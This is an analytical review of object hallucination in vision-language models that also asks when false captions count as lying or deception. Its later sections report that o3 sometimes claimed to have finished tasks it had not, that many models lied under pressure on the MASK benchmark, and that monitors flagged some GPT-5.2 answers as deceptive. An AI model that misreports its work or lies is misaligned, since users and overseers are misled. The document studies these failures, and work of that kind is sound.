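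Che and colleagues also erased the same patches at earlier stages. CHAIR-s was 39.0 percent when they erased them from the photograph and 40.4 percent from the encoder's output, close to the 38.8 percent for image tokens. They infer that the problem comes from the image and has little to do with the encoder or connector. But erasing the papaya from the photograph also prevents the encoder from misreading it, so an encoder error would produce the same result.

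An appendix to *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* attributes 80 percent of hallucinated objects to "visual bias" and only 8.6 percent to the language prior. The calculation starts from the finding that 20 percent of the objects stayed in the caption after heavy noise had hidden most of the picture. EAZY failed to remove 43 percent of those, or 8.6 percent of the total. The other 80 percent count as visual because they disappeared from the caption when the noise was added. However, the noise also makes the scene hard to recognise. A language prior that needs a recognisable scene to trigger it would also stop producing its usual objects, and the calculation would wrongly count them as visual. The 80 percent is better read as the share of hallucinations that depend on the image in some way.

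Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by changing appearance and context independently. For example, they could edit the fruit stand image to replace the papayas with pineapples, so that apples are as likely in the scene as before but nothing looks like one. If the caption no longer mentions apples, the papayas' appearance was responsible, and if it still does, the scene was. The reverse test would put a papaya on an office desk. Researchers could also copy the three suspect tokens into the input for a photograph of a street. If the model then reported apples, that would be strong evidence that the tokens carry a false percept, since a street gives little reason to expect fruit.

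Another approach would be to edit the encoder's activations. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into separate features, to find and remove individual visual concepts inside CLIP. In one of the failures it analyzes on CLIP-blind pairs, removing concepts related to sitting took two rounds. Middle layers mostly encoded objects, and later layers mostly encoded whole scenes. If removing an "apple" feature stopped the hallucination at the fruit stand but removing a "market" feature didn't, the encoder had represented an apple. If only removing the "market" feature stopped it, that would point to context.

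### Damaged documents

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, extend the perceptual view to documents. They define perceptual hallucination as the production of information "as if perceived, despite absent or damaged visual evidence". Their benchmark, DocHallu, contains 2,671 pairs of original and damaged document images across three tasks. Every model they tested invented content for the damaged copies, and did so more often for numbers than for text. Screening the answers with a language model reduced users' exposure to invented content by 36 percent on average, and by 88 percent at best.

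Hwang and colleagues looked for the source of the errors using activation patching, which involves running a model on two versions of an input, copying some of the activations from one run into the other, and checking whether the answer changes. They found a strong link between the hallucinations and errors that arise in the vision encoder and can grow as the model writes its answer. Some link is to be expected because the two runs differ only in the image, so copying the encoder's entire output from the intact page would amount to showing the model that page. Patching can locate where the damage enters the computation, but it doesn't necessarily reveal whether the encoder represented a wrong number or no number at all.

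Whether "perceptual" is the right word depends on where the error arises. Suppose a coffee stain covers the middle digit of a total on an invoice, and the model reads out 482. If the encoder represented the edge of the stain as an 8, the model misperceived the digit. If the encoder represented only a stain and the language model supplied an 8 because a total needs a digit there, the model guessed, which is closer to confabulation. Hwang and colleagues' definition covers both cases because it depends on what the model writes and what is on the page. Other writers use the word even more loosely. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies "perceptual hallucination" to any claim about visual content that isn't in the image, whatever the cause.

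The higher rate for numbers fits both explanations. Context can often restore a damaged word but rarely a damaged digit, so a model would get more numbers wrong whether it misread them or guessed. *Seeing is Believing?*, another study of degraded documents, favours guessing, arguing that models often fail to recognise that the text is blurred or hidden and then rely too heavily on linguistic priors. The model would then be both misperceiving the image, because it misses the damage, and guessing what was underneath.

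Legible misprints make a cleaner test because the correct reading is still visible in the image. *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) reports results on CHAOS-Bench, which changes one character in two or three words on each page, so that "garden" might become "gardon". A model scores well if it copies the altered words exactly. Writing "garden" looks like a typical effect of a language prior, but the score improved by 2.6 percent when only the encoder's training was changed, so that it also learned to reconstruct images. The encoder may have been representing the misprint as the familiar word, so an error in perception may itself come from a prior.

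### Perceptual error and honesty

If LLaVA's encoder represented a papaya as an apple, the false caption was no more dishonest than a driver's report of seeing a cat when he mistook a plastic bag for one. The error doesn't show that the model is honest either, because a model disposed to mislead its users would make the same mistake.

This holds only if the error is purely perceptual and no later part of the model represents the apple as absent. The cases of the glove and the stained invoice are less clear, because the encoder may have represented the ball or the stain correctly while the model still stated something its visual input didn't support.

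## The view that language priors override adequate visual evidence

On this view, the image tokens contain enough evidence for a correct answer, but the language model gives more weight to patterns it learned from text. *NoLan* illustrates this with a picture of Snow White and six dwarfs. LLaVA-1.5-13B answered that there were seven, and it gave the same answer when the researchers left the picture out. Texts about Snow White nearly always mention seven dwarfs, so the model could have got its answer from text alone.

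An experiment that supports this view has to show that the false answer follows the model's expectations and that the visual evidence was good enough for a correct answer. Without the second finding, the model may have relied on its expectations because the visual evidence was inadequate, as with the stained invoice.

### Errors that fit the preceding words

In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues compared the object words in captions with the output of two simple predictors. The first received only the image and gave a probability for each COCO category. They averaged these probabilities over the objects a caption mentioned to get its image consistency. The second received only the preceding words and ranked the possible next words. Language consistency is 1/*R*, where *R* is the rank of the word the captioning system wrote, so it is 1 for the top-ranked word and 0.5 for the second.

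One system captioned a photograph of a plate of food "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", although there was no fork. The image predictor listed a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the language predictor listed "fork" first, then "spoon" and "bowl". The error therefore fits the preceding words much better than the picture.

Rohrbach and colleagues then removed parts of the TopDown system one at a time. With all its parts, 7.5 percent of the objects it mentioned were absent from the image (CHAIR-i). When it received a single averaged vector for each image instead of a grid of local features, the rate rose to 17.8 percent. Versions that hallucinated less tended to make errors consistent with the image predictor, while those that hallucinated more tended to make errors consistent with the language predictor. This compares systems, so it doesn't show that hallucinated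 words always fit the text better than the image.

These results show that errors can follow expectations, but not that the visual evidence was adequate. The versions with the most language-like errors also had the poorest visual input. A system with only a vague summary of the picture has to rely on the preceding words, so the perceptual view predicts the same pattern.

### Whether CLIP detects what LLaVA gets wrong

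*NoLan* tests the visual evidence directly. It takes the random POPE questions on COCO photographs that LLaVA-1.5 answered wrongly and tests the model's vision encoder, CLIP, on them alone, by measuring how well each photograph matches the text "A photo of a [object]". CLIP gave the right answer in 83.0 percent of these cases, and the paper concludes that hallucinations come mainly from the language model's priors.

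However, most of these cases were not hallucinations. LLaVA-1.5's precision of 92.1 percent and recall of 72.8 percent on these questions imply that about 81 percent of its errors were objects it had missed. CLIP's scores on the same errors, a precision of 83.7 percent and a recall of 98.3 percent, lead to nearly the same figure. If *p* is the share of questions about present objects, then

$$0.983p + (1-p) - 0.983p\left(\frac{1}{0.837}-1\right) = 0.830$$

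The first term is the share of questions on which CLIP correctly answered "yes", and the rest is the share on which it correctly answered "no". The solution is *p* ≈ 0.82. The close agreement between the two calculations confirms that "positive" in these scores means that the object is present. For the 3,000 questions in this version of POPE, the figures work out roughly as follows:

| LLaVA-1.5's error | Number of errors | CLIP was right |
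|---|---|---|
| Answered "no" about a present object | 410 | 400 (98 percent) |
| Answered "yes" about an absent object | 90 | 14 (15 percent) |

CLIP answered "yes" to about 96 percent of these questions. A program that always answered "yes" would have been right 82 percent of the time, so CLIP's 83 percent accuracy is hardly evidence that it detected anything. CLIP usually made the same mistake as LLaVA in the cases that really were hallucinations. The perceptual view predicts this, but it isn't strong evidence for that view, because a lower threshold for a match would make CLIP answer "yes" more often whatever the picture showed.

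It remains possible that CLIP represented many of the missed objects well enough and LLaVA failed to use the information. But that would be a different failure from reporting an object that isn't there.

### Answers with and without the image

*NoLan* also compares LLaVA-1.5's probabilities for the next token when it has the image (*p*ₘ) with its probabilities when it has only the text (*p*ᵤ). The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

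$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_m \,\|\, p_u) = \sum_{w} p_m(w)\log\frac{p_m(w)}{p_u(w)}$$

The average divergence was 1.20 when the model answered correctly and 0.46 when it didn't. The image therefore changed the model's output less when the answer was wrong.

This result holds despite the problem with the CLIP figure, but it has more than one explanation. The divergence would be small whether a prior overrode good evidence or the object was dark or tiny and gave the model little evidence. Most of the wrong answers are again missed objects, which are often hard to see.

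In an appendix, *NoLan* defines hallucination as an answer that is almost independent of the image, and proves that the average divergence measures this dependence. The definition excludes some clear cases of object hallucination. For example, when LLaVA-1.5 described apples because of the papayas at the fruit stand, its answer was false but depended strongly on the image.

LLaVA-1.5's answers without the image also show little sign of a general prior towards "yes". Its precision and recall in that condition imply that it answered "yes" for about 45 percent of the present objects and 50 percent of the absent ones. It may still have had strong expectations about particular objects, but a general tendency to answer "yes" can't explain its false answers in this test.

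### Subtracting the language prior

*NoLan* uses the same comparison to correct the model's output. At each step, the program runs the model with and without the image and combines the two sets of scores:

$$l = l_m + \alpha\,(l_m - l_u)$$

Here *l*ₘ is a word's score with the image, *l*ᵤ is its score without it, and α sets the strength of the correction. The formula increases whatever change the image made. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "yes" and "no", and the question is whether there is a mouse on a desk that has only a keyboard and a laptop:

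| | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the image | 3.0 | 1.0 | 88 percent |
| With the image | 2.0 | 1.6 | 60 percent |
| Corrected, with α = 1 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 23 percent |

The image lowered the score for "yes" by 1.0 and raised the score for "no" by 0.6, but "yes" still scored higher. The correction applies the same changes again, which gives "no" the higher score.

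This basic version always uses α = 1. A second version, NoLan-Plus, uses a stronger correction when the two sets of probabilities are closer together:

$$\alpha = 0.8\left(\tanh\frac{1}{\gamma} + 1\right)$$

γ is the average of the KL divergences in the two directions. In the example it is about 0.23, which makes α about 1.6 and reduces the probability of "yes" to 10 percent. In practice the strength varies little. At the average divergences that *NoLan* reports, α would be about 1.59 for wrong answers and 1.45 for correct ones.

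NoLan-Plus raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE's COCO questions from 83.3 to 87.1 percent in the random version, from 81.9 to 85.8 percent in the popular version, and from 79.0 to 83.8 percent in the adversarial version. The largest gain on any model and dataset was 8.4 points. On the adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" about absent objects about 9 percent of the time, down from about 15 percent, and it also missed fewer objects that were present.

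Contrastive decoding methods aim to remove the prior by subtracting the scores that a model gives under worse conditions, such as a distorted image or no image. A drop in errors suggests that the prior caused them, but other research disputes that the methods work for this reason. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) calls the improvements on POPE "highly misleading". *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) concludes that they come from a change in how the program picks tokens, and recommends comparing new methods with greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most probable token.

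*NoLan* compares its method with random sampling instead. If "yes" has a probability of 60 percent, sampling still produces "no" in four runs out of ten. The correction makes the less probable answer rarer even when there is no language prior to remove. If the scores for "yes" and "no" without the image are equal, α = 1 doubles the gap between the scores with the image and raises the probability of "yes" from 60 to 69 percent. Choosing the more probable answer more often would reduce both false "yes" and false "no" answers, as happened with LLaVA-1.5.

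The unmodified 7B version of LLaVA in Jing and colleagues' tests scored slightly higher than NoLan-Plus on all three versions of POPE. Differences in set-up may explain some of this, but the result suggests that much of NoLan-Plus's gain came from comparing it with a weak baseline.

On the random questions, NoLan-Plus reduced InstructBLIP's false "yes" answers from about 18 to 3 percent of absent objects, but the share of present objects the model missed rose from 21 to 26 percent. The correction made the model more likely to answer "no", which reduces hallucinations whether or not the model uses the picture better.

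### Pictures that lack an expected part

Researchers can also test for priors by changing a picture so that the usual answer becomes wrong. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, removed a familiar part, such as an aeroplane's engines, from each of 118 photographs. They used an image-editing model for most of the pictures and checked every result by eye. They then asked ten large models, the newest from early 2026, whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

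On the original photographs, the models correctly reported the part as visible in 93 to 98 percent of cases. On the edited ones, they correctly answered "not visible" in only 44 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 75 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) of cases. But Claude's false answers more often indicated that the evidence was poor. It chose "hard to see" for 40 percent of the missing parts and "clearly visible" for only 16 percent, the lowest rate of the ten models, while Qwen 3.5 Flash chose "clearly visible" for 52 percent.

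Guo and colleagues also gave the models a simulated report from an object detector that had not found the part. When the report came after the first answer, Qwen 3.5 Plus's accuracy rose from 48 to 74 percent, but most of the others gained less than ten points. Tools for cropping and adjusting the picture made little difference. In one case, a model cropped the picture around an aeroplane's tail, which clearly showed that the horizontal stabiliser was missing, but the model answered that the crop had cut it off. More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.2 either. Its accuracy was 65 percent without reasoning and 58 percent at the highest setting, a difference that could be due to chance.

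The cropped tail is a good example of an expectation persisting despite clear evidence. The overall scores are harder to interpret because two object detectors, which don't generate text, did no better than the vision-language models. With the best possible threshold, OWLv2 was correct on about 66 percent of the original and edited pictures combined, and YOLOE on about 61 percent. At a threshold that let OWLv2 find 80 percent of the parts in the originals, it correctly identified only 42 percent of the missing parts as absent.

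Guo and colleagues note that the detectors fail differently. OWLv2, for instance, mistook the hole of a drinking fountain's bubbler for a drain hole. Still, the detectors' scores suggest that some of these pictures are difficult. The expectation could also be in the vision encoder, as with the misprint "gardon". An encoder trained on thousands of pictures of aeroplanes with engines might represent engines on any aeroplane.

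### Inverted illusions

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates memory from vision more carefully, using classic illusions such as the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which two equal circles look unequal because one is surrounded by large circles and the other by small ones. Models often answer correctly that the two are equal. They may have compared the circles, or recognised the illusion and recalled the standard answer.

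To find out, the researchers changed the circles so that they really did differ. They also made control versions of both pictures without the surrounding circles. Across 27 kinds of illusion, each model had to answer a question and its opposite, such as whether the two shapes were the same and whether they were different. It got credit only if both answers were right. These are some of the results, in percent:

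| Model | Illusion, original | Illusion, changed | Control, original | Control, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4 | 14.1 | 74.5 | 10.7 |

GPT-5 answered correctly for about half of the changed controls but almost none of the changed illusions. Both had the same kind of change to their shapes, so the model could often detect such a change when the picture didn't resemble a famous illusion. This is much stronger evidence that expectation overrode the visual information than a wrong answer alone would be.

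Sun and colleagues divide the fall in accuracy on the illusions by the fall on the controls. For GPT-5 this is 87.3 / 44.3, or 1.97, so the change reduced its accuracy about twice as much when the illusion was recognisable. The ratio was 1.01 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.13 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The Qwen model also failed on most of the changed controls, which suggests that it couldn't detect the difference. The researchers conclude that different models give the same wrong answer for different reasons, so neither view is right about all of them.

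Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare the shapes carefully. On illusions of size, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 64 points on the changed pictures but fell by 84 points on the original pictures. They take the rise as a sign that the model could see the difference once the instruction suppressed its memory. But a model that was comparing the shapes should have done well on both sets. The instruction may simply have replaced one standard answer, "the same", with another, "different".

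### Prompts that overstate a count

The tests so far concern expectations from training, but a prompt can also create an expectation. Rudman and colleagues asked three models to count the objects in a picture and kept only the pictures that a model had counted correctly. They then asked it to describe a larger number, such as four waterlilies when there were three. This selection is useful because it establishes that the model can get the right count from the picture.

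When a picture showed two to four objects, the models accepted the false number in about 20 to 40 percent of cases, mostly when that number was only one too high. When it showed more than four, they accepted the false number in up to 80 or 90 percent of cases, even when it was far too high. One model described 59 cats in a picture of nine.

To find the cause, the researchers examined attention heads. Each layer of a language model computes attention several times in parallel, and each of these parallel units is a head. The researchers replaced the output of one head at a time with its average, which removes the information that the head carries about a particular input. They then ranked the heads by how often this made the model switch from the false number to the true one, and disabled the top three to ten together:

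| Model | False count, before | False count, after | True count, before | True count, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.6 | 1.4 | 45.7 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.5 | 3.2 | 37.7 | 70.7 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.1 | 10.2 | 30.5 | 70.9 |

Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers had little effect. With the selected heads disabled, the models could still count when the prompt contained no false number, and LLaVA-OneVision counted slightly better. The selected heads also affected answers about colour. When the prompt mentioned a purple banana and the picture showed a yellow one, disabling them reduced LLaVA-OneVision's acceptance of the wrong colour from 99 to 5 percent of responses.

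Many of these heads are in the first layer of the language model. The two most influential heads were the same in LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, which use the same language model but different vision encoders. This suggests the copying mechanism came from the language model rather than from training on images.

The evidence for this view is less clear for pictures with many objects. Even when a model counted them correctly, it gave more probability to neighbouring numbers than it did with fewer objects, so its count was weaker evidence against the number in the prompt. This uncertainty correlated moderately with accepting the false number in Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro (0.37 and 0.46), but only weakly in LLaVA-OneVision (0.10).

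The mechanism also doesn't seem to explain most ordinary object hallucinations. Disabling the heads left POPE accuracy unchanged for LLaVA-OneVision and raised it by only one point for the other two models. A question such as "Is there a lamp?" contains no false statement for these heads to copy.

### Evidence that the encoder has and the model does not use

Researchers can also compare a model's answers with the information its own encoder provides. Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, found that models can do worse on visual tasks than their encoders do alone. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports that models often failed to say whether two circles overlapped when the gap between them was small, even though simple classifiers could read the answer from the encoder's vectors with high accuracy, both before and after the connector. The language model therefore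 received the information but didn't turn it into a correct answer.

*Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports a similar gap for the slant of textured surfaces. A simple probe on the vision tokens explained 98.8 percent of the variation in one measure of slant, and another distinguished convex from concave surfaces with 96 percent accuracy. The models' own answers were much less reliable. The paper tested four encoders of different designs and located the problem at the point where visual information reaches the language model.

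*Encoded but Unused* (2026) distinguishes errors in which the evidence is missing from the encoder's output from errors in which it is present but has no effect. The second kind was the main problem in tests of two models and three visual attributes.

These comparisons favour the encoder because researchers train the probe on many examples of one task, while the vision-language model usually has to do the task without such training. In *Anchored, Not Graded*, the models did reasonably well after similar training. The tasks also involve geometry more than the presence of objects, so they don't directly show that LLaVA had usable evidence that there was no lamp.

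A model can also fail to use visual evidence without a language prior overriding it. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that models use visual information much better when they can attach a name to it. They matched familiar objects or faces between pictures more accurately than unfamiliar ones, even when their internal vectors contained enough detail for both. Training on the task reduced the problem. In these cases the language model may have no strong expectation, only a poor ability to use details it has no word for.

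### Why errors increase later in a caption

Hallucinated objects tend to appear late in a caption. If language priors cause them, the obvious explanation is that the model's own text gradually replaces the picture as the main influence on the next word.

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap*, tested this by measuring how much LLaVA-1.5-7B's predictions changed when they removed the image but kept the text written so far. In 100 captions, the image strongly influenced object words in the first fifth of the text and had much less influence afterwards. The hallucination rate was about ten times as high in the remaining four fifths as in the first fifth. *NoLan* reports a similar decline in the image's influence, with average KL divergence falling from 1.36 at the first token to 0.42 at the thirteenth. Some of this decline is harmless, because many later words,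 such as "of" after "in front", can be predicted without the image.

Early errors can also lead to later ones. Rohrbach and colleagues prevented TopDown from naming absent objects and compared the resulting captions with its normal ones. In 47.3 percent of cases, the two captions also differed after the hallucinated word. For example, a hallucinated cat could lead to a hallucinated chair, or a hallucinated dog to a frisbee.

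Zheng, Qian and colleagues, in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, object that length itself may not be the cause. They suggest that once a model has described everything it can recognise, it adds things that would fit, to keep the description complete and coherent without repeating itself. To test this, they cropped pictures to about a third of their area, leaving fewer objects to describe, and hallucinations appeared earlier in the response. The same happened when they put two sentences describing the picture into the prompt and asked for other details.

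The cropping experiment is the more convincing of the two because it leaves the prompt unchanged. Adding sentences to the prompt also gives the model more text to rely on, so it doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of having nothing new to say.

Zheng and colleagues also gave each picture five different prompts. On average, only about 30 percent of the hallucinated objects appeared in just one of the five responses. The repeated errors must depend on something in the picture, which might be the general scene or a misleading detail such as the papayas. Late errors also have a simpler explanation, because captions usually begin with the largest and clearest objects and later objects have weaker visual evidence. An error's position in the caption therefore doesn't show whether a growing prior or poor perception caused it.

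Asking the model about the image again without the caption helps separate real objects from hallucinated ones. Liu, Wen and colleagues told LLaVA-1.5 to name anything in the picture with a single word or phrase, and recorded the probability of each object from the original caption. A randomly chosen real object had a higher probability than a randomly chosen hallucinated one 85 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent when they used the probabilities from the caption itself. The picture was the same both times, so the caption probabilities did not reflect all the visual evidence the model could use.

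They turned this check into a method for correcting captions. The model writes three captions, a program removes sentences with doubtful objects, and the model combines what remains. This reduced LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-i from 15.4 to 5.3 percent, even though the final captions were slightly longer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell from 9.9 to 3.1 percent, but its captions left out more real objects. These results support the view that many false objects in captions come from the surrounding text, since the same model can often reject them when given the picture without that text.

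### Unused evidence and honesty

If language priors override adequate evidence, the model is misusing what its encoder provided. This is closer to dishonesty than a perceptual error is, because the system contained the correct information. But a system can contain information without believing it. Suppose an office assistant tells a caller that a meeting is at three, its usual time, because he hasn't read an email moving it to four. He isn't lying, even though the right time was on his computer. Visual evidence that never affects the model's answer may be like the unread email.

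The miscounted waterlilies are a harder case, because the model could state the right number when asked. A person who described four flowers after counting three would know the description was false, unless he had forgotten or wasn't paying attention. But the model answered the two prompts in separate runs. Its correct answer to "How many?" doesn't show that it had worked out the number when it responded to "Describe the four waterlilies". The influential heads in the first layer suggest that it may have copied "four" before it made much use of the picture.

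## When a false description would count as dishonest

A contradiction like the one about the waterlilies isn't necessarily dishonest. Philosophers and AI developers define dishonesty in several ways, and the same false answer can be dishonest under one definition but not another. LLaVA's false "yes" about the lamp is a simple case for comparing these definitions.

### Lying

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying. A person lies if she makes a statement she believes is false to someone else and intends that person to believe it. Under this definition, a lie can turn out to be true.

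LLaVA said "yes" when asked whether the photograph showed a lamp, but there was no lamp. Whether it lied depends on what it believed and intended. If it believed there was a lamp, it made a mistake. It lied if it believed there was no lamp and said "yes" to mislead the user, and that would have been a lie even if a lamp had been standing unnoticed in the background.

The best argument for this strict definition is that it singles out the case people worry about most, a system that has the right answer and hides it. If every false caption counted as a lie, a model that perceives images poorly would get the same label as one that conceals what it sees.

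The strongest objection to calling LLaVA dishonest is that it may have no beliefs to contradict and no intentions towards the user. At each step it computes scores for the next token, and nothing in that procedure obviously represents a listener or what the listener will come to think. The traditional definition of lying also requires the speaker to believe that she is addressing a person who can understand her. Someone could reply that no single brain cell represents a listener either, and that an intention is a pattern in the whole system. That reply needs evidence of such a pattern. One false "yes" about a lamp isn't enough, but it could be evidence if a model gave false answers mainly when the user couldn't check them.

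*Lying and Deception* reports that several philosophers have recently argued that lying doesn't require an intention to deceive. A boy with chocolate round his mouth may deny eating the cake although he knows his mother won't believe him, and many people would still call this a lie. On this view, a researcher would not have to show that LLaVA intended to deceive, only that it asserted something it believed to be false. To establish what a system believes, *Truthful AI* suggests ascribing beliefs that predict what the system does when it acts competently and that correspond to the computations behind its behaviour.

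It is also hard to decide which part of the system has to hold the belief. *Truthful AI* describes a company spokesperson who says something she believes, while other staff know it to be false. We might say that the company lied, although she didn't. Similarly, LLaVA's vision encoder could represent a scene as having no lamp while the language model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no" when asked whether there is one. The comparison is imperfect, because the staff could have corrected the spokesperson and chose not to, whereas the encoder passes on its vectors and has no further part in the answer.

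### Eliciting a belief before applying pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, turned the definition of lying into a test for language models. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. The test has four steps:

1. The researchers give the model a pressure prompt, which describes a situation where a false statement would be useful, such as writing a press statement for a company with something to hide.
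2. They ask the model about the same fact three times in neutral words. If the fact is a yes/no matter, they add two indirect questions.
3. Another language model reads the responses and records which version of the fact each one asserts.
4. A program compares the statement under pressure with the belief. If they differ, the model has lied.

Ren and colleagues wrote 1,500 such examples and tested 30 models. Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of examples that drew a lie ranged from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 percent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs but lower honesty scores (rank correlations with training compute of 0.87 and −0.60).

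MASK uses text alone, but researchers could adapt it to photographs. Suppose a customer wants to claim insurance for a broken lamp and asks a model to describe the photograph of the dog in a way that supports the claim. These are some of the possible results:

| Neutral answers | Statement under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| There is no lamp | "The photograph shows a lamp." | Lie |
| There is a lamp | "The photograph shows a lamp." | Honest, but the belief is inaccurate |
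| There is a lamp | "The photograph shows no lamp." | Lie, although the statement is true |
| The answers conflict | "The photograph shows a lamp." | No belief, so no lie |
| There is no lamp | "The background is hard to describe." | Evasion, so no lie |

LLaVA's real answer came from a neutral question, so MASK would treat it as evidence of what the model believes. MASK would record a false belief if the model answered related questions consistently and no belief if it didn't, but it could not record a lie in either case. Ren and colleagues intended this, since their definition of lying excludes hallucinations. But it also means that MASK can't detect a model that registers the lamp's absence internally and still answers "yes" to a neutral question.

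The waterlily description looks more like a lie in this sense, because it contradicts the model's own count. However, Ren and colleagues avoid prompts that might change what the model believes, and a request to describe four waterlilies could do that.

According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), one of MASK's six types of prompt gives the model the relevant facts privately and then encourages it to tell the user something else. This type has no separate question about belief, because the facts are already in the prompt. A photograph also puts the facts into the input, but the neutral questions are still needed there, because without them a model that misread the post as a lamp would appear to be lying.

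Poor vision could also make a model look honest. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, and neither evasions nor inconsistent answers count as lies. A model that sees so poorly that its answers are always inconsistent would get a perfect score. The same effect may explain part of the negative correlation between computing power and honesty, because larger models gave consistent answers more often and so had more beliefs to contradict.

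MASK's main weakness as a test for lying is that it doesn't measure intention. Ren and colleagues infer intention from the situations they chose, in which someone could plausibly use the output to deceive. But a model that writes a false press statement on request may be less like a liar than like an actor, who doesn't usually mean the audience to believe his lines. To check their results, the researchers asked GPT-4o about its earlier statements in a follow-up without the pressure. Its replies agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6 percent of the clear cases. This suggests that the model could often identify its false statements as false, though it doesn't show that it meant anyone to believe them.

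### Lies without beliefs

*Truthful AI* avoids the problem by redefining a lie, for AI systems, as a false statement that some process has strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. The argument for this definition is that the harm doesn't depend on what the system believes. A customer who buys a useless product because of an AI's sales talk loses the same amount of money whether or not the AI had beliefs about the product.

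The definition also suggests an experiment in which researchers change the facts, change what benefits the system, and see which of the two the statement follows. If a model reports a lamp whenever doing so would earn it a better rating, whatever the photograph shows, its report is a lie in this sense. A model could learn to do this if the people who rated its captions liked rich detail and didn't check it against the picture.

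TopDown, the 2018 captioning system, showed a mild form of this effect when it hallucinated more after training to maximise CIDEr. But the need to match people's captions also pushed it considerably towards truth. In the LLaVA lamp example, there is no sign that the false "yes" benefited the model. A general tendency to answer "yes" could be a purposeless side effect of training.

The objection to this account is that it calls things lies that no one would normally call lies. The flower of a bee orchid looks like a female bee and attracts males, which then carry its pollen. Natural selection shaped the flower for the plant's benefit and not for accuracy, but the orchid isn't a liar. *Truthful AI* accepts that its usage differs from ordinary usage. It also notes that people's self-serving biases are a weak version of the same thing, and that we don't call all of them lies.

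For practical standards, *Truthful AI* favours testing for negligent falsehoods, which are statements that were unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The judgement depends on what information the system had and what AI of its time could do with it. LLaVA had a photograph of a dog on grass, and a good model of its time could probably have told that there was no lamp, so the answer was plausibly negligent. Calling it negligent criticises the answer, and perhaps the developers, but leaves open whether the model was dishonest.

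### Misreporting one's own evidence

A statement can also be dishonest about the speaker. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines deception as a response to the user that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. For example, OpenAI's earlier o3 model sometimes said it had completed tasks that it hadn't. By this definition, neither a false belief about the world nor a failed attempt is deceptive in itself. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 Thinking sometimes received a coding task that didn't match the program it was working on, and tended to write the whole program from scratch. The company calls this arguably benign, because the model tried to do what the user asked and didn't falsely claim success.

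On this account, the wording of the answer matters. Suppose a blind user asks about the photograph and the model replies, "I can see a lamp." With this reply, the model claims both that there is a lamp and that it found the lamp in the picture. The user cannot check for a lamp, so the claim about seeing is her main reason to believe there is one. If the model predicted the word "lamp" from other words rather than from the image, the reply misleads her about the model's evidence, even if the model has no belief about the lamp that the reply could contradict.

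The same reply could mislead her even if the photograph did contain a lamp. A model that would have answered "yes" to any picture gives her a correct answer but a false impression of how it produced that answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case. John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but she was out with him the night before. By the traditional definition, Mary didn't lie, though she tried to deceive John.

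The best argument for this account is that researchers can apply it without deciding whether the model has beliefs. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can compare the reasoning with the answer. If the reasoning describes the shape behind the dog as probably a post and the answer describes a brass lamp, the answer is deceptive. Before releasing GPT-5.2 Thinking, OpenAI used monitors of this kind on real traffic and classed 1.6 percent of the model's responses as deceptive. The categories included false claims about what a tool had returned and answers more confident than the reasoning behind them.

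But this method depends on written reasoning, and LLaVA gave a one-word answer without any, so a monitor had nothing to compare the answer with. Even when a model writes out its reasoning, the reasoning may contain the same mistake as the answer. If the model writes "there is a lamp behind the dog" in its reasoning and repeats this in its answer, the two agree even though the picture has no lamp. A researcher would have to examine the model's activations to find out what led it to mention one.

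Another objection is that the definition doesn't require intention, and things can misrepresent their own state without it. When a faulty petrol gauge shows a full tank that is actually empty, we call the gauge broken rather than dishonest. OpenAI's partial answer is that training can teach a model to misreport. If graders reward confident answers that they can't check, a model may learn to sound certain even when its reasoning is uncertain. This is closer to deception than a faulty gauge is, because the model is rewarded for misreporting. But someone would have to show that training had this effect in the case of the lamp, and "I can see" may simply be a phrase the model learned from conversations about pictures.

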